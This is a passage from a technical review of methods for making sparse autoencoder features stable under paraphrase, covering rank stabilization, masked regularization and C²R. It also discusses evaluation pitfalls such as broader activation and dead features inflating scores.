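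The penalty concerns only the order of the scores. At k = 128, the scores near the cutoff are often negative. If B_R is −0.30, a feature that scores −0.10 on the paraphrase incurs no penalty, but the ReLU still sets it to zero. The method therefore doesn't directly prevent features from turning off when their own scores fall below zero.

### Results and comparisons

The main test used 1,712 text pairs from 856 source texts that had not been used to choose the method or its settings. Rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555 in the GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128. Reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888, and the share of live features (those active at least once) stayed at 96.7%.

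The gain was smaller or absent in other models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, sensitivity rose by 1.7 percentage points, from 0.929 to 0.946. Because it was already high, this small gain removed about a quarter of the losses. In Gemma 2 9B, which had much more room to improve, sensitivity fell by 0.8 points, from 0.647 to 0.639. That is about the size of the standard error and so consistent with no effect. Huang and colleagues point out that Gemma's cutoff is much less crowded than Qwen's. This may explain the difference, since the method works on the order of scores at the cutoff, but two models are too few to establish the link.

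They also compared several training objectives on the smaller collection of 148 pairs that they used to choose their settings:

| Added training objective | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Make the two active sets agree | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment of the two texts | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
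| Wider margin at the cutoff for rare features | 0.562 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
| Wider margin at the cutoff everywhere | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |

Just making the two active sets agree achieved more than half of the gain. Huang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of λ and R for their own method and chose the best, but report no such search for the alternatives. All 16 combinations helped, by 8.7 points on average, compared with 7.1 for agreement between active sets. They did not test the agreement objective on the larger collection, so the evidence that training on paraphrase pairs helps is stronger than the evidence that ranking is the best way to do it.

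Widening the margin everywhere reduced the share of texts with a near-tie at the cutoff from 54.0% to 26.8%, as intended. But rare features became less stable, the SAE became much worse at reconstructing the activation h, and nearly a quarter of the features stopped activating altogether. One likely reason is that many features near the cutoff each contribute a little to the reconstruction. To open a gap there, the SAE has to push some of their scores up or down regardless of what h contains.

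A wide gap at the cutoff on the original text also doesn't determine which features will rank above the cutoff on the paraphrase. A feature can fall from 100th place to 140th whether the gap is wide or narrow. Rank stabilization changed which features stayed above the cutoff but left it as crowded as before, at 54.4%.

The damage may be partly due to how strongly the researchers applied the penalty. Reconstruction, crowding and sensitivity were almost unchanged in a variant that also penalised a narrow gap between the kth score and the next. The paper doesn't explain why such similar penalties had such different effects.

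### Masked regularization

Other training methods address problems related to stability under rewording. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace each token of the training text with "..." with 30% probability. They run the masked text through the language model and train the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss. Masking is meant to reduce absorption by breaking up frequent combinations of tokens.

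They tested this on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 4,096 features. With about 20 features active at a time, the absorption score (higher means less absorption) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma. With 80 or 160 active features, Gemma's score fell slightly.

They also trained probes on the SAE features and ran them on the eight tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues whose test texts differ from the training texts. Masking improved the average AUROC by 1.5 points in Pythia and 2.4 in Gemma, although probes on the model's own activations still did better. Some of those tasks involve translated text or altered names, so the result is partly relevant to changes in wording. But it measures whether a probe that combines features still works, which it can do even if individual features drop out.

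Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not test whether features survive paraphrase, and their loss gives no direct reason to expect that they would. The loss never compares a masked text with the unmasked version, so an SAE could reconstruct both well using different features.

### Cross-sample consistency regularization

The "consistency" in cross-sample consistency regularization, or C²R, refers to different texts that share a concept, which one feature should represent in all of them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that makes it costly to divide a concept between two similar features:

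L_C²R = (1/n) Σ_i ρ_i² (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

Here n is the dictionary width, and j is the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to that of feature i. The similarity ρ_i is the cosine between the two directions, with negative values set to zero. The norm ‖z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of feature i's squared values across a batch of training samples.

Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 in 100 samples. If one feature represents it in all of them, that feature's norm is √100 = 10. If two features represent it in 50 samples each, their norms add up to 2√50 ≈ 14.1, so splitting the concept increases the penalty. A standard sparsity penalty, which adds up the values, would be 100 either way. The factor ρ_i² is close to zero for features with unrelated directions, so the penalty has little effect on them.

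In five training runs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, C²R reduced the average absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066. Reconstruction and label scores hardly changed. A Matryoshka SAE had even less absorption (0.036), but its reconstruction was slightly worse. C²R also reduced absorption in Llama 3 8B from 0.147 to 0.041.

Jin and colleagues also measured how many features a concept splits into and whether editing features changes the right facts in the model's output, among other things, but they did not measure stability under rewording. Less absorption should prevent some feature losses under paraphrase, but not those that happen because a feature's score is close to the cutoff. Bolik and colleagues' results suggest that absorption was not the main cause of the losses they found.

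The names of other methods can be misread in a similar way. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make different training runs produce the same features, which is separate from stability under rewording. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) has the same goal, and in a small experiment on images of digits, its method raised the share of features common to several runs from 1.9% to 22.5%.

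*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer, with a loss that encourages one part of the dictionary to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. But neighbouring tokens come from the same text, so the loss doesn't compare different wordings. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues for training on longer spans, because an SAE trained with this loss still learns to rebuild individual tokens, which rewards encoding surface details.

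### How a repair can look good without helping

Training an SAE to score well on a measure makes that measure a weaker test of the SAE. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this for its own method, in which some features carry a value from token to token. Those features score well on smoothness partly because the formula allows only small changes. A paraphrase loss creates the same risk, because an SAE can reduce the loss in several ways without making its features more useful.

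The easiest way to make features more stable is to make them active on more texts of every kind. Huang and colleagues checked for this with mismatched paraphrases, which are paraphrases of a different source text. After their repair, the share of active rare features that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share also active on a mismatched one rose from 45.2% to 50.7%.

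If the repair had only made features switch on at random in 10% of the cases where they would have been off, the mismatched figure would have risen from 45.2% to 50.7%, which matches the observed rise. The true figure would have risen from 69.0% to 72.1%, so broader activation would explain about half of the 6.5-point gain. This estimate is rough, since the rise in the mismatched figure is less than twice its standard error. Even so, a repaired SAE needs a new floor, because the old one may be too low.

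A repair can also raise average sensitivity by making unstable features stop activating. Suppose half of 100 features have a sensitivity of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, for an average of 0.70. If 25 of the unstable ones stop activating on any text, the average rises to 0.77 although no feature has improved. Widening the margin everywhere produced this kind of misleading result. Sensitivity rose from 0.952 to 0.998 for common features and from 0.578 to 0.619 for medium-frequency features, so reporting only those two groups would have made the worst SAE in the comparison look like an improvement.

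Label scores can mislead in the same way. When Jin and colleagues removed the factor ρ² from their penalty, so that it also penalized unrelated features, the label score rose from 0.924 to 0.987, the highest in their comparison. But a score for how well the SAE preserves the language model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

Huang and colleagues used different source texts for training and testing, but GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases from the same instruction. The repaired SAE may therefore be more stable only under the kinds of substitutions GPT-4o prefers. They also trained and tested on activations averaged over each text, whereas most people read features at single tokens. A stricter test would use paraphrases written by people or another model and read the features token by token.

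Finally, a repair can blunt differences that matter. An SAE that gives "the patient received 3 doses" and "the patient received 8 doses" the same features will pass many paraphrase tests. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, uses this example and measures the response to an edit as

D = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / ‖z(x)‖

which is the change in the feature values relative to their original size. The training method raises the weakest responses by penalising the SAE when some edits of a given type produce much larger responses than others. This worked for every type of edit in the main experiment, across three language models. However, those types included synonyms and typos as well as negation and changed numbers, so the method can make features less stable under harmless changes.

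The measure itself is useful for checking a repair, if the tester computes it separately for edits that should matter and edits that should not. These invented results show the difference:

| SAE | Average D for synonyms | Average D for negation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After repair A | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| After repair B | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Both repairs look equally good on synonyms, but repair B achieved this by making the SAE respond less to everything.

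### Whether a repair also helps in the worst case

No published study appears to have tested whether training on harmless changes makes SAE features more stable under adversarial ones. Huang and colleagues did not run an adversarial search on their repaired SAE, and Li and colleagues ran adversarial searches only on SAEs with ordinary training.

Rank stabilization may bring only a small benefit. Its penalty disappears once a feature scores 0.01 above the combined score of its competitors, a small margin for these SAEs. That margin may be enough to keep a feature active under another ordinary paraphrase, but a search that can choose any token can change the scores far more. The penalty also applies only to GPT-4o's paraphrases, while the most damaging tokens often come from programming code or another writing system.

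A test of this would run the same search from scratch on an ordinary SAE and a repaired one, with the same number of attempts for each. Li and colleagues found that their disruptive tokens lost much of their effect on another model, so reusing tokens found for the original SAE could make any retrained SAE look more robust.
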